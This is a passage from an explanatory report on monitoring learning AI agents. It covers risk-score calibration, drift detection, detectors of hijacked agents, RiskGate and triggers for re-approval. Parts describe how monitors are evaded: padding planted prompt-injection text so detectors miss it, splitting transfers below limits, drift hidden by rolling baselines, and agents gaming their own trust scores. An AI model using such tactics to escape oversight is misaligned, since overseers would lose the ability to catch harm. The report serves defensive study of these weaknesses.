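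The consequences must include what customers do because of something the agent told them. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after buying his ticket. He bought a full-fare ticket, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about $812. A limit on the chatbot's payments would not have prevented this loss, because the chatbot had made no payment.

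Kaptein and colleagues point out that a fleet of agents generates more approval requests than people can meaningfully read, and that a reviewer under time pressure may approve requests without properly checking them. In the formula above, $d$ falls as the queue grows, so each extra review makes the others less valuable. Kaptein and colleagues also warn that someone can manipulate an agent into reaching the approval step through a series of harmless-looking actions. The reviewer sees only the last action unless the system also shows the earlier ones.

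### Checking that the score is a probability

This arithmetic works only if the score is calibrated. Among all actions with a score of $q$, a share $q$ must turn out to be harmful:

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{score} = q) = q$$

Severity ratings are easy to mistake for probabilities because they often run from 0 to 1 too. In Kaptein and colleagues' graded leak rule, an external email scores 0.8 after a read of level 4 data. Suppose such an email leaks data once in a thousand times and a leak costs $5,000. The expected loss is $5, which is less than the cost of a review. Someone who reads the 0.8 as a probability would calculate an expected loss of $4,000. Even level 1 data scores 0.2, far above a review threshold of 0.16%, so staff would have to review every such email regardless of its score.

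To check calibration, the shop can group past actions by score and compare each group's average score with the share that proved harmful. If 1,000 refunds scored around 5% and 120 of them were fraudulent, the scores understated the risk by more than half. The shop also has to check that fraudulent refunds tend to score higher than honest ones, because a program that gave every refund the average fraud rate would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing which ones to review.

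The outcomes are harder to collect than the scores. A refused refund leaves no record of what would have happened if it had been approved, and a fraud that nobody noticed looks like an honest refund. Staff therefore need to investigate a random sample of both refused and approved cases. Some outcomes also arrive late. Aldridge and Krawciw note that a fraud monitor has to wait for chargebacks, the reversals made after a cardholder disputes a payment.

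All of this takes much longer when harms are rare. If 0.16% of payments are fraudulent, 1,000 payments contain 1.6 frauds on average, and the chance of seeing none is $0.9984^{1000}$, or about 20%. A week without fraud is therefore only weak evidence that the rate is lower. To rule out a rate of 0.16% or more with 95% confidence, the company needs about 1,870 payments in a row without fraud. To measure the rate to within a quarter of its value, it needs about 60 frauds, or roughly 38,000 payments. At 1,000 payments a week, that takes almost nine months, which is longer than a learning agent is likely to stay the same, and it takes even longer if only some of the payments have scores near the threshold.

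A company can speed this up by planting test frauds or counting near misses, but testers set the rate of harm in a test, so it doesn't estimate the real rate. Asking the agent how sure it is doesn't help much either. Aldridge and Krawciw consider a language model's declared confidence unreliable and base their kill switch on signals from inside the model. Those signals also need a calibration check before anyone reads them as probabilities of harm.

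### Tracing risk to its source

A score can rise without giving any hint of the cause. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a statistical model that estimates where an AI system's risk comes from while the system runs. They define risk as expected harm (the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up) and divide it among datasets, hardware, and models or algorithms:

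$$R \approx R^{(D)} + R^{(H)} + R^{(M)}$$

Each component has its own risk budget (for example, $R^{(D)}$ may not exceed $B^{(D)}$), so a very safe model can't make up for a dangerous dataset. In the Agentic Risk Score, by contrast, a low rating can make up for a high one.

Nobody can observe the three risks directly. CENTRY treats the system as a black box and works from what goes in and what the system does, a pair $y_t = (x_t, a_t)$ at each time $t$. From the history of these pairs it estimates a hidden state with four parts, marked $F$, $D$, $H$ and $M$. The part marked $F$ is fast and covers the ordinary ups and downs of the system's interactions. The other three change slowly and represent the risk in each component. Each estimate is a bell curve (in several dimensions), with a mean and a spread that expresses how uncertain it is. The model then repeats a cycle:

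1. **Predict.** It calculates how probable each possible next interaction is.
2. **Surprise.** It takes the negative logarithm of the probability it had given to what then happened. An event it had put at 50% has a surprise of 0.7, and one it had put at 1% has a surprise of 4.6.
3. **Explain.** It updates the hidden state by approximate Bayesian inference, shifting its estimates towards the causes that would have made the observed behaviour more likely.
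4. **Learn.** It adjusts its own settings, including those that govern how it intervenes.

The estimates become a risk rating for each component. CENTRY can respond by restricting a dataset, limiting computing power or changing how the system uses a model, but it does not choose the system's actions.

A simple version of the Bayesian step, with two causes in place of bell curves, shows how much it can achieve. The shop sees the share of refunds its agent pays rise from 60% to 75% and suspects either the vendor's new model or the notes in the agent's memory, with a probability of 50% each. If both would produce the rise equally well, seeing the rise changes nothing and the odds stay even. The shop then goes back to the old model for a week, and the share remains at 75%. Say that this result has a probability of 0.8 if the memory is to blame and 0.1 if the model is:

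$$P(\text{memory} \mid \text{still } 75\%) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5} \approx 0.89$$

Separating the causes required an intervention. Banerjee and Raju accept that behaviour alone does not uniquely identify what each component contributed. They would train CENTRY on a database of cases in which controlled experiments, audits or incident investigations support the link between a behaviour and its cause. New cases from live use would stay provisional until later evidence supports the explanation, so that the system does not learn from its own guesses.

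Banerjee and Raju support CENTRY with theorems and an illustrative example, and list no experiments among their contributions. The theorems assume conditions that a learning agent may not meet. One aim is to keep every component within its budget over a set period with probability at least $1 - \delta$. This requires calibrated estimates of how likely a breach is, which are slow to establish for rare harms. CENTRY also assumes that the component risks change more slowly than the interactions. The sudden collapse of Shao and colleagues' simulated customer-service agent doesn't fit that assumption, and CENTRY might at first treat such a jump as ordinary fluctuation.

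### Scores that follow conduct

Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, score conduct directly and don't try to infer hidden causes. They work at Ericsson, and their scores apply to the software tools that AI agents use to run mobile networks, where one vendor's agent often relies on another vendor's tool. A tool starts at 100 and loses points for bad behaviour, so a high score is good:

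$$\text{trust} = \max\left(0,\; 100 - \sum_i w_i\, p_i\right)$$

Each penalty $p_i$ runs from 0 to 100 and the weights add up to one. The penalties are for recommendations that stray from an approved baseline, access outside the tool's permitted area, worse network performance after the tool's changes, inconsistent answers, and recent anomalies. The anomaly penalty fades with time.

In the worked example, a tool that recommends antenna settings receives a faulty update. Its recommendations drift, and a penalty of 60 at a weight of 0.3 lowers its score from 100 to 82. Network performance then suffers, and a penalty of 40 at a weight of 0.25 lowers the score to 72. An anomaly lowers it by 3 more points to 69, and the tool loses its trusted status. If a single action had caused both the drift and the performance loss within a minute, a rule against double counting would have applied only the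 larger of those two penalties, and the tool would have kept its status with 79 points.

| State | What the tool may do | How it drops to this state | How it moves up again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Everything | – | – |
| Monitored | Everything, under closer watch | Score below 70 | 14 days without an anomaly and a score of at least 80 |
| Restricted | Read only | Score below 50, after 24 hours in Monitored | Operator's approval and a score of at least 70 |
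| Revoked | Nothing | Score below 20, after 4 hours in Restricted | Operator's approval and a repaired cause |

A new tool first spends at least seven days in a learning state. Repeated revocations double that period, up to eight weeks. A tool whose score falls below 70 must reach 80 to regain its status, so small changes in the score don't keep flipping the status.

Tools lose trust one level at a time, so that operators can catch a mistaken penalty. As a result, a trusted tool whose score falls below 20 in a single event drops only to Monitored and can keep changing the network for another 24 hours. Full revocation takes at least 28 hours unless an operator changes the thresholds. A refund agent on the same schedule would handle about 140 more requests in that first day. A shop that borrowed this design would also need an emergency stop, such as the unconditional forbid rule that AWS describes.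 Here too, the weights can hide a serious breach. In one of the paper's illustrations, access outside the permitted area deducts 15 points, and that penalty alone leaves a tool with a perfect score at 85 and still fully trusted.

When a tool loses trust, the tools that depend on it may be working from bad data. Sharma and colleagues pass on part of the penalty. If the original penalty is $P_0$, a tool $h$ steps away loses

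$$\Delta S = P_0 \cdot \gamma^{h}$$

with $\gamma$ set at 0.5 and a limit of three steps. The 18-point drift penalty costs a direct dependant 9 points, the next tool 4.5 and the one after that 2.25. This damping keeps one fault from shutting down a whole network. In simulation, 68.3% of the tools that these cascades restricted really were affected, and the cascades caught 91.7% of the affected tools. The setup favours the method, since the researchers planted some of the faults in tools that a cascade had already reached. A higher $\gamma$ of 0.9 reduced false alarms from 31.7% to 19.5%, but more tools changed status after each fault.

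Good conduct is evidence about the agent as it was at the time, and a learning agent may have changed since. After an update, the shop has to decide how much the old score still counts. Sharma and colleagues also leave deliberate manipulation to later work, although they recognise that vendors have reason to exaggerate the faults of competitors' tools and hide their own. An agent that can infer its own score may also learn to act in ways that raise it.

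### Stale weights, missing data and ignored scores

A correctly calculated score can still be wrong if its inputs are out of date. If the shop approved its refund agent before switching on the memory, it would have rated mutability at 2, counting only vendor updates, and the equally weighted score would have been 2.25. With memory the score should be 2.5, but the recorded score won't change until someone rates the agent again. Costs change too. If the average supplier payment doubles to $10,000, the threshold for review should fall to 0.08%. Aldridge and Krawciw want companies to review the costs in a fraud system each time they retrain it. They add that a drift monitor using those same costs to measure losses will under-react to wrongful refusals if the company has set their cost too low.

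Missing data can look like good behaviour. The trust formula subtracts points for signs of trouble, so a sensor that has stopped reporting has the same effect on the score as a perfect record. Sharma and colleagues partly address this by assigning a cautious default state, instead of full trust, to tools from vendors that don't report. Aldridge and Krawciw apply the same principle to limits, saying that a company should treat an agent's power as unbounded if nobody has documented a ceiling on what it can do. Marín and Chaudhary's design likewise sets a bound on unobservable risk and keeps a safety margin above it.

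A high score is useless if nobody acts on it. In a simulation by Sharma and colleagues, a faulty tool affected an average of 7.71 services when there were no trust scores, 3.82 when each vendor kept its scores to itself, and 3.01 when a warning went to every vendor whose agents used the tool. The researchers chose the delays in the simulation, and that choice determined the direction of the result. Still, it is realistic that one company's agents would keep using a tool that another company has already downgraded.

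Inside a single company, the gap is more often organisational. Aldridge and Krawciw found that of 75 large American money managers whose filings disclosed some use of AI, only 24 also disclosed a formal governance policy. A guardrail can apply an action score automatically, but a person has to act on a score for the whole agent. The shop could write into its procedures that when the refund agent's score reaches 2.5, the head of customer service must get a drift monitor running within a week, and that until it is running, the agent needs staff approval to pay more than €50.

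## Detecting that an agent's behaviour has changed

A risk score describes an agent as it was when last rated, so the shop also needs a way to notice later changes. It can record what the agent does, summarise a period of normal work as a *baseline*, and compare recent behaviour with it. A gradual shift away from the baseline is called *behavioural drift*. Drift may be useful learning or a growing risk, and these measurements can't always distinguish the two.

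### What to log

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that logging systems usually record the inputs and results of each step, along with times and costs. They less often record the agent's stated reasons or the permissions it acted under, and nobody can fully restore this information later if it wasn't logged. Some tools reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but the result is a guess. Handovers between agents often go unrecorded too, even when each agent's own log is complete.

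For a learning agent, the log also has to show which version of the agent acted. The shop could keep these entries for every action:

| Entry | Example | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, memory, tools, instructions and rule set | Memory as of 3 March | Did the behaviour change with an update? |
| Session, stated goal and stated reasons | "Resolve refund request" | Is this a new job, or the old job done differently? |
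| Tool, inputs and result | Refund of €175, paid | What did the agent do? |
| Memory notes the agent read | "Refunds bring high ratings" | Could a note have influenced the action? |
| Permission and guardrail decision | Rule "refund-limit", version 2: allow | What did the agent try after a refusal? |
| Later outcome | Chargeback after 40 days | Did the action do harm? |

Software inside the agent's program can record goals and notes, but only if the program exposes them. The gateway in front of the tools records every call that passes through it, but few of the reasons for those calls. Wang, Sun and colleagues found few systems that combine the two. The shop could get payment records from the gateway's log and goals from the agent's own log, and match them by session number.

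### Choosing a baseline and a window

A baseline has to be large enough to show what is normal. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) uses an agent's first 20 interactions as its baseline. If an agent pays 60% of requests, a sample of 20 could easily show anything from 40% to 80%, and a tool that accounts for 5% of its actions has a 36% chance of not appearing. The refund agent's first week, with 1,000 requests, would show the share to within about three percentage points. But one week in January contains no Christmas returns, so the shop should expect alarms in December that aren't caused by learning.

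The *window* is the stretch of recent behaviour that the shop compares with the baseline. A short window shows a sudden change quickly but is noisy. A long window can reveal smaller shifts, but it dilutes a sudden change with weeks of older, normal behaviour. Shao and colleagues observed both sudden and gradual declines, so the shop needs one window of about a day and another of a month.

### Measuring the shift

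Suppose that in the baseline 70% of the agent's actions were order look-ups, 25% were payments and 5% were emails, and that in the latest window the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%. The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* measures how far the new shares $p_k$ have moved from the baseline shares $q_k$:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \ln\frac{p_k}{q_k} = 0.60\ln\frac{0.60}{0.70} + 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.25} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.05} \approx 0.072$$

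The result is in nats because the calculation uses natural logarithms. With base-2 logarithms, it would be 0.104 bits. The divergence is zero only when the shares are identical. The shares of emails and look-ups each changed by ten percentage points, but the share of emails tripled, so emails account for the increase in the sum.

Even an unchanged agent will show some divergence by chance. For a window of $n$ actions from such an agent, $2nD$ roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. With three categories, the distribution has two degrees of freedom, and $2nD$ exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. With 50 actions, $2nD$ is 7.2, so the shop can flag the shift at the 5% level. With 30 actions it is 4.3, and the shop needs at least 42 to flag the shift. A shift half as large, to 65%, 25% and 10%, has a divergence of 0.021 and needs about 142 actions.

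These figures are approximate because they assume that the baseline is exact and that each action is independent of the one before. In fact, an agent that has just looked up an order is more likely to make a payment. The approximation is also poor for rare actions such as emails, which at the baseline rate would appear only 2.5 times on average in 50 actions. A safer method is to draw thousands of windows from the baseline by computer and see how large the divergence gets by chance.

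The divergence becomes infinite if the agent uses a tool that never appeared in the baseline, because $q_k$ is then zero. This will happen often with agents that write their own tools. The shop can either give unseen tools a small share of the baseline or use the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*, which compares each set of shares with the average of the two and never exceeds 0.69 nats. In the example it is 0.015. For quantities such as response times or refund amounts, the shop can use the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether recent values tend to rank higher or lower than those in the baseline.

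### When to raise an alarm

Testing an unchanged agent every day at the 5% level should produce about 18 false alarms a year, and more if several measures are tested. Rath's rule signals a change only after a stability index has stayed below its threshold for three windows in a row. If the windows were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, three in a row would occur by chance about once in 8,000 tries. But overlapping windows share most of their data, so three breaches in a row may be little more evidence than one.

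Rare harm makes false alarms a much bigger problem. Suppose a company has 10,000 agent sessions, 5 of them harmful, and a detector that catches 90% of harmful sessions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. It raises 4.5 true alarms on average and about 100 false ones (1% of 9,995). Only 4 or 5 of about 104 alarms are real. In general, if a share $\pi$ of sessions is harmful, the share of alarms that are real, called the *precision*, is

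$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate}}{\pi \cdot \text{detection rate} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

Here the precision, the share of alarms that are real, is about 4%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.045%, or about one harmless session in 2,200. To be 95% confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is that low, the company would have to run it on roughly 6,700 harmless sessions without an alarm.

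A detector with 4% precision can still be worth having. With the costs from the supplier example, reviewing all 104 alarms at $8 each comes to about $830, far less than the $5,000 lost to one fraudulent payment. Blocking all 104 sessions without review would cost about $4,000, at $40 for each wrongful refusal. So the detector is better used to choose sessions for staff to review than to block sessions automatically.

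### Error rates on recorded runs

Published tests rarely reflect this. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. A hijacked agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in something it reads, such as an email.

They then ran their own tests on two sets of logs. AgentDrift, which is unrelated to Rath's paper, consists of synthetic sessions written by a language model. AgentDojo contains recorded runs in which five commercial models, now at least one generation old, did office, banking and travel tasks in simulated environments. These logs come from real agents, but not from a business with real customers.

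Two of the detectors in the table were trained on AgentDrift. The other, AlignmentCheck, is a prompt from Meta for checking, with a language model, whether each action serves a goal the user never set. The last column shows each detector's precision, calculated with the precision formula, if 5 in 10,000 sessions are harmful.

| Detector and test data | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision if 2% are harmful | Precision if 0.05% are harmful |
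|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on tool counts and behaviour, AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| Neural network reading the order of tools, AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 0.8% |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 1.1% |

The false-alarm rate also depends on how closely harmless sessions resemble attacks. The logistic regression flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of those that were hard to tell from attacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an earlier detector with an even higher false-alarm rate of 66.7% on synthetic data.

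None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo sessions better than chance. One that read the full text had been almost perfect on AgentDrift, but it had learned quirks of how the data were generated. For example, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the benign training sessions and in under 5% of the attacked ones. AlignmentCheck was trained on neither dataset and did much better on AgentDojo, but Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so the result may be inflated.

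New tools can cause false alarms, which matters especially for agents that write their own. When Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of all the tools, as if every one were new, the neural network's false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding a fifth of the tool names at random during training kept the rate between 5% and 7%. A shop that buys a detector should therefore test it on the shop's own logs, and again whenever its agent gets new tools.

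All these detectors analysed sessions after they had finished. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a model that checks each step during the run and halts the agent before the next one if it finds an anomaly. Halting the agent can prevent harm, but every false alarm interrupts a job.

### Comparing behaviour within a stated goal

Some apparent drift is only a change in workload. Suppose the refund agent also answers questions about deliveries, and payments make up 30% of its actions on refunds and none of its actions on deliveries. If deliveries grow from a fifth of its actions to half, payments fall from 24% of all its actions to 15%, even though the agent does each job as before.

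Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *MI9*, a framework from the bank Barclays published in August 2025, deal with this by keeping a separate baseline for each goal the agent states. They call the comparison goal-conditioned. It works as follows:

1. For each goal, the system counts types of event, uses of each tool and features of the order in which they occur.
2. It compares recent behaviour with the baseline for the same goal, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence for counts and the Mann-Whitney test for quantities such as response times.
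3. If behaviour has shifted while the goal has stayed the same, it raises a drift signal. The signal adds to the agent's risk and may lead to closer monitoring or a review, but drift alone doesn't count as a violation.
4. If the agent declares a new goal, the system adopts a new baseline only when the agent's behaviour and outside information fit the declared goal. Otherwise an agent could explain away any change by announcing a new goal.

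The method is meant to separate legitimate adaptation from compromise, but it only partly does so. It removes false alarms caused by a change of job. However, the refund agent's goal of resolving refund requests stays the same as it learns, and both good and bad lessons appear as drift within that goal. The agent makes fewer calls per refund whether it stops making a redundant look-up or stops checking the purchase date. The divergence could be the same in both cases, so someone has to look at which call has disappeared.

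The evaluation doesn't establish whether the method works. It used 1,033 synthetic scenarios. One version of Google's Gemini wrote the scenarios and calculated the scores, and another generated the logs. MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing monitoring tools. These scores are for the whole framework, including its permission checks and sequence rules, so they don't isolate the drift detector's contribution. The dataset's list of attack types includes prompt injection and data poisoning but has no category for gradual drift or useful learning.

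The paper also reports a false positive rate of 0.0121%, but Wang, Singhal and colleagues define this as false alarms divided by all detections. By that definition, the detector with the 1% false-alarm rate would have a false positive rate of 96%. A rate defined this way depends on how many scenarios are harmful, and only 362 of the 1,033 were benign. A business where harm is rare therefore can't use the reported figure to predict how many false alarms it would get.

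### Agent Drift and its simulated workflows

How quickly do agents drift? Rath's figures are among those that other papers cite, and they come from 847 simulated workflows in business automation, finance and compliance. Rath modelled teams of agents on the characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude 3 models, and tracked them with an Agent Stability Index. The index combines 12 measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfectly stable, in four groups:

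| Group | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of responses | 0.30 | Similar answers to equivalent requests |
| Use of tools | 0.25 | Which tools, in what order and with what inputs |
| Coordination between agents | 0.25 | Agreement, messages per handover |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Types of error, how often people step in |

In the simulation, detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. Drifted systems completed 50.6% of tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones, and needed about three times as many human interventions. Drift counted as detectable when the index fell below 0.85, but the alarm rule requires an index below 0.75 for three windows, so the alarm would come later. The median also partly reflects the simulation's design, because the first full window of 50 interactions follows a baseline of 20 and ends at interaction 70, which is the earliest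 the index could show drift.

The simulation's assumptions determine how fast its agents drift, so the 73 interactions and the lost tasks are projections and don't reliably show how often real agents get worse. Marín and Chaudhary nevertheless cite them as observed data supporting their claim that unmanaged agents cross a safety limit within hundreds of operations.

The index also has a weakness that doesn't depend on the simulation. If an agent switches to entirely different tools, so that one of the three tool measures drops from 1 to 0 and nothing else changes, the index falls by only $0.25/3$, to 0.917, which raises no alarm. The shop would do better to set a threshold for each measure as well as for the average.

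### RiskGate

Marín and Chaudhary's system, RiskGate (April 2026), uses drift to decide whether the agent may act. Its rule is to allow an action $x$ only if

$$S(x) \ge \hat{B}(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{B}(x) = U(x) + SB(x) + RG(x)$$

Here $S(x)$ is the agent's observed capacity to act correctly, which RiskGate estimates from how well the action fits its normal behaviour. $\hat{B}(x)$ is an upper estimate of the risk that a check of one action can't reveal, and $\varepsilon$ is a safety margin. The hidden risk has three terms:

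- **Uncertainty, $U$**, comes from drift. RiskGate calculates the Kullback-Leibler divergence for the last 300 transaction outcomes and, separately, for the last 200 tool calls.
- **Structural bias, $SB$**, covers unequal treatment. RiskGate raises an alert if it blocks one group of customers at a rate more than 25 percentage points away from everyone else's and the gap is statistically significant.
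- **The reality gap, $RG$**, covers sequences whose steps look harmless one at a time, such as several transfers just below an approval limit.

The inequality is a design principle. In the software it becomes a series of separate checks, any of which can block an action.

RiskGate sets each channel's starting threshold by simulating 5,000 windows from the baseline and taking the divergence that only 0.5% of them exceed. With two channels, an unchanged agent then has at most a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm at any one check. RiskGate checks at every action, so the chance of a false alarm over a day is higher.

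An algorithm then adjusts the thresholds with use. It tries seven or eight candidates and favours those that have recently earned the best rewards: +1.5 for a correct block, +0.5 for correctly allowing an action, −1 for a missed anomaly and −2 for a false alarm. These rewards penalise false alarms more than missed harm, although Marín and Chaudhary say they express the opposite preference. If an action is anomalous with probability $p$, blocking it earns $1.5p - 2(1-p)$ on average and allowing it earns $-p + 0.5(1-p)$, so blocking is better only when $p$ exceeds 50%. In the supplier example, refusing a payment was already cheaper than letting it through at a probability of 0.79%. Users of this method should derive the rewards from actual costs. The algorithm also has to learn from feedback that arrives late.

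RiskGate also tries to predict when the agent will cross a limit. It calculates how much room is left before each of three limits (on drift, on bias and on the stability of its own tuning) and combines them with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 into a viability index $VI$, which runs from −1 to +1. It fits a straight line through the last 50 values. If the line slopes downwards with slope $b$, the predicted time left is

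$$t^* = -\frac{VI}{b}$$

An index of 0.6 that falls by 0.017 a second will reach zero in about 35 seconds. But because the index is an average, it can hide that the agent is close to one limit. In the paper's worked example, a credit agent blocks more and more applicants from a minority group. After 300 applications the index is 0.760 and falling slowly, so the forecast gives another 1,219 applications. A forecast for the bias limit alone would give only about 181. Overstating the time left is dangerous, though Marín and Chaudhary call such errors conservative. They suggest fixing the problem with a separate forecast for each limit. In the example, another trigger, based on a target for the gap between groups, activates at application 300.

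When a trigger fires, RiskGate's Autopilot can tighten thresholds or, as a last resort, stop the agent. It can never loosen thresholds, because an attacker might then provoke it into raising the drift threshold and drift further without setting off an alarm. The drawback is that mistaken restrictions build up until a person removes them. The threshold-tuning algorithm can still move to a looser setting as feedback comes in. Marín and Chaudhary accept this because it does so slowly and on evidence.

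RiskGate has no quantitative empirical evaluation, and its worked examples use assumed numbers. Marín and Chaudhary compare the design with eleven documented failures of real agents in a laboratory, and judge that it would cover two well, eight partly and one poorly.

### A baseline that follows the drift

Many monitoring systems update the baseline so that seasonal and accepted changes don't keep setting off alarms, but the updates can also hide the drift the system is supposed to find. Suppose the refund agent's share of paid requests rises from 60% in January to 75% in April, in twelve weekly steps of 1.25 points. If the shop compares each week's 1,000 requests with the previous week's, the expected change gives a $2nD$ of at most about 0.8, even if the previous week's share is treated as exact. That is below the 3.84 needed for an alarm at the 5% level with two categories.

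If the shop keeps the January baseline instead, the rise passes the same threshold in the third week, when the agent pays 63.75% of requests. The agent behaves the same way in both comparisons, so only the choice of baseline determines whether the shop detects the change. A sudden jump to 75% would have needed only 39 requests to pass the threshold.

A system that keeps learning what is normal, as RiskGate's behavioural profile does, is vulnerable to this problem. The shop can protect itself by freezing a copy of the baseline at approval and replacing it only after someone has reviewed and accepted the change. It can also still compare the agent's behaviour with last month's to catch sudden jumps. The frozen copy will cause more alarms in December, and someone will have to decide after each one whether the agent needs fresh approval.

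### A new strategy that looks normal

A detector can also miss harm because the harmful strategy leaves the counts almost unchanged. Marín and Chaudhary work through an attack in which an agent makes five transfers of $4,800 to the same account, each below a $5,000 limit. After four of them, the divergence in tool use is 0.002 bits, far below the threshold of 0.085. The viability index hardly moves. What stops the fifth transfer is a rule about sequences, which looks for three or more transfers to one destination that are each below the limit but together reach it. (By those terms, RiskGate should already have blocked the third.)

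The rule works because someone anticipated the trick. If the agent sent the money to five different accounts, the rule would not apply and the tool counts would look the same. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their categories can't show changes in destinations or amounts, and they propose further channels for response times, costs and error codes. But adding channels requires a stricter threshold for each one to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 1%. With five channels, each would be allowed a false-alarm rate of 0.2% instead of 0.5%, so each could detect only larger shifts.

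An attacker can also manipulate what the detector measures. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the attacker's planted text, the logistic regression's detection rate fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, and the neural network's fell from 68.2% to zero. Both relied on the length of what the agent read, which the padding increased. The researchers didn't check whether the padded attacks would still succeed against the agents.

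Counting tools would probably miss the refund agent's split refunds, because 20 splits a week add only 20 payments to about 750. Counting payments per order would reveal them at once if almost no orders in the baseline had two payments, but the shop has to think of that measure first. To find strategies that nobody has thought to count, staff can read a random sample of sessions that raised no alarm. If they read 50 of the week's 1,000 requests, they have about a 64% chance of seeing at least one of the 20 splits.

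## Deciding when a changed agent needs fresh approval

Once the shop knows that its agent has changed, it has four options. It can let the agent *continue* and record the change. It can *restrict* the agent, for example by having staff handle some of its payments, or *reassess* it by repeating some or all of the approval tests. Or it can *suspend* the agent until someone makes a decision. The shop will often restrict and reassess the agent at the same time, because customers still expect refunds while the tests run.

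Suspending the agent can cost more than the harm it prevents. Suppose staff time costs €8 per request. The agent now pays 750 requests a week by itself, so suspending it for a week costs about €6,000. If the only harmful change is the 20 split refunds a week, the shop is losing at most 20 × €175 = €3,500 a week, even if every second payment is unjustified. If 45 orders a week get a second payment, including those 20, sending only second payments to staff costs 45 × €8 = €360 a week. However, the shop can restrict the agent this precisely only if it knows what has changed. After an unexplained alarm, it needs a broader restriction, such as staff approval for every payment above €50.

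### Which changes should trigger a decision

Requiring full approval after every saved note would make learning impractical. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) separates two questions: whether the change affects anything the approval depended on and, if so, whether a fresh check alters the agent's effective authority, meaning what it may actually do. The source of the change doesn't settle either question, so an agent's own learning is neither exempt nor automatically a reason for fresh approval. If the refund agent notes that one carrier delivers a day late, the approval probably still holds. But if it notes that regular customers needn't send a photo of the damage, it has dropped a condition for payment. Many notes are harder to classify, so the shop also has to test the agent with the note loaded.

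*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes giving each approval an expiry date and a machine-readable list of changes that void it. Such changes include a new field of use, actions with more serious consequences, the removal of a critical control, new access, and a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes targeted tests for minor changes to a robot and a renewed evaluation when its core behaviour or exposure to hazards changes. The table adapts these proposals to the refund agent.

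| Trigger | First response | Check before full approval |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the model | Keep the old version, or restrict if the new one is already live | Repeat the approval tests |
| New tool | Continue without the tool | Test the tool alone and in combination with the others |
| Access to new data | Continue without the access | Test for leaks and review who needs the data |
| New purpose | Continue the old job only | Approve the new job from the beginning |
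| Agent's own update | Continue if an advance plan covers it, otherwise hold it back | Test behaviour with the update loaded |
| Drift alarm with no known cause | Restrict | Find the cause, then reassess if it affects the approval |
| Unregistered change to the instructions | Suspend | Find out who made the change and test it |
| Removal of a critical control, or serious harm | Suspend | Restore the control, repair the cause and reassess |

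*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that a bank register each version of an agent's instructions with a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the text. If the hash doesn't match the registered one when the agent runs, the agent would stop until someone has reviewed the change.

New tools need attention because they give an agent new powers and put it in new situations. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes that outside bodies certify agents, gives the example of a tool that can alter a database. An agent with this tool may need to ask its user for approval in more situations. The developer would therefore have to renew the agent's certificate, though a minor update could go through a faster procedure.

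An agent can also lose its approval without changing. Under the scheme in *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), an authority could withdraw a certificate if the evidence behind it proved inaccurate or if regulators changed their thresholds.

The shop's existing log is the easiest evidence to get for a decision. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replays logged jobs to estimate the effect of a proposed change. Suppose the shop wants the guardrail to refuse any second payment on an order. For orders with one payment, the log already contains the outcome. If a refusal ends the job, the shop can assign that outcome a fixed value. But if the agent may try something else after the refusal, the log doesn't show what it would do.

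Zhao and colleagues tested two changes of this kind with agents that typed commands in an isolated computer environment. A log of 7,200 jobs was not enough to decide whether to approve either change. They then reran only the blocked jobs, from saved copies of the system's state, and reached the same decisions as a live test while making half as many calls to the agent. That reduction assumes the log already exists. The method also assumes that the agent doesn't anticipate the change, which is doubtful for an agent that remembers earlier refusals. An organization can rerun jobs this way only if it started saving copies of the system's state before it needed them.

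### Approving a range of changes in advance

If a product changes every month, its maker may prefer to get a range of future changes approved at the start. A US statute has allowed this for medical devices since December 2022. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* with its device. Once the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without applying again. The FDA's current non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, a method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their impact. The December 2024 edition explains the same three parts in detail.

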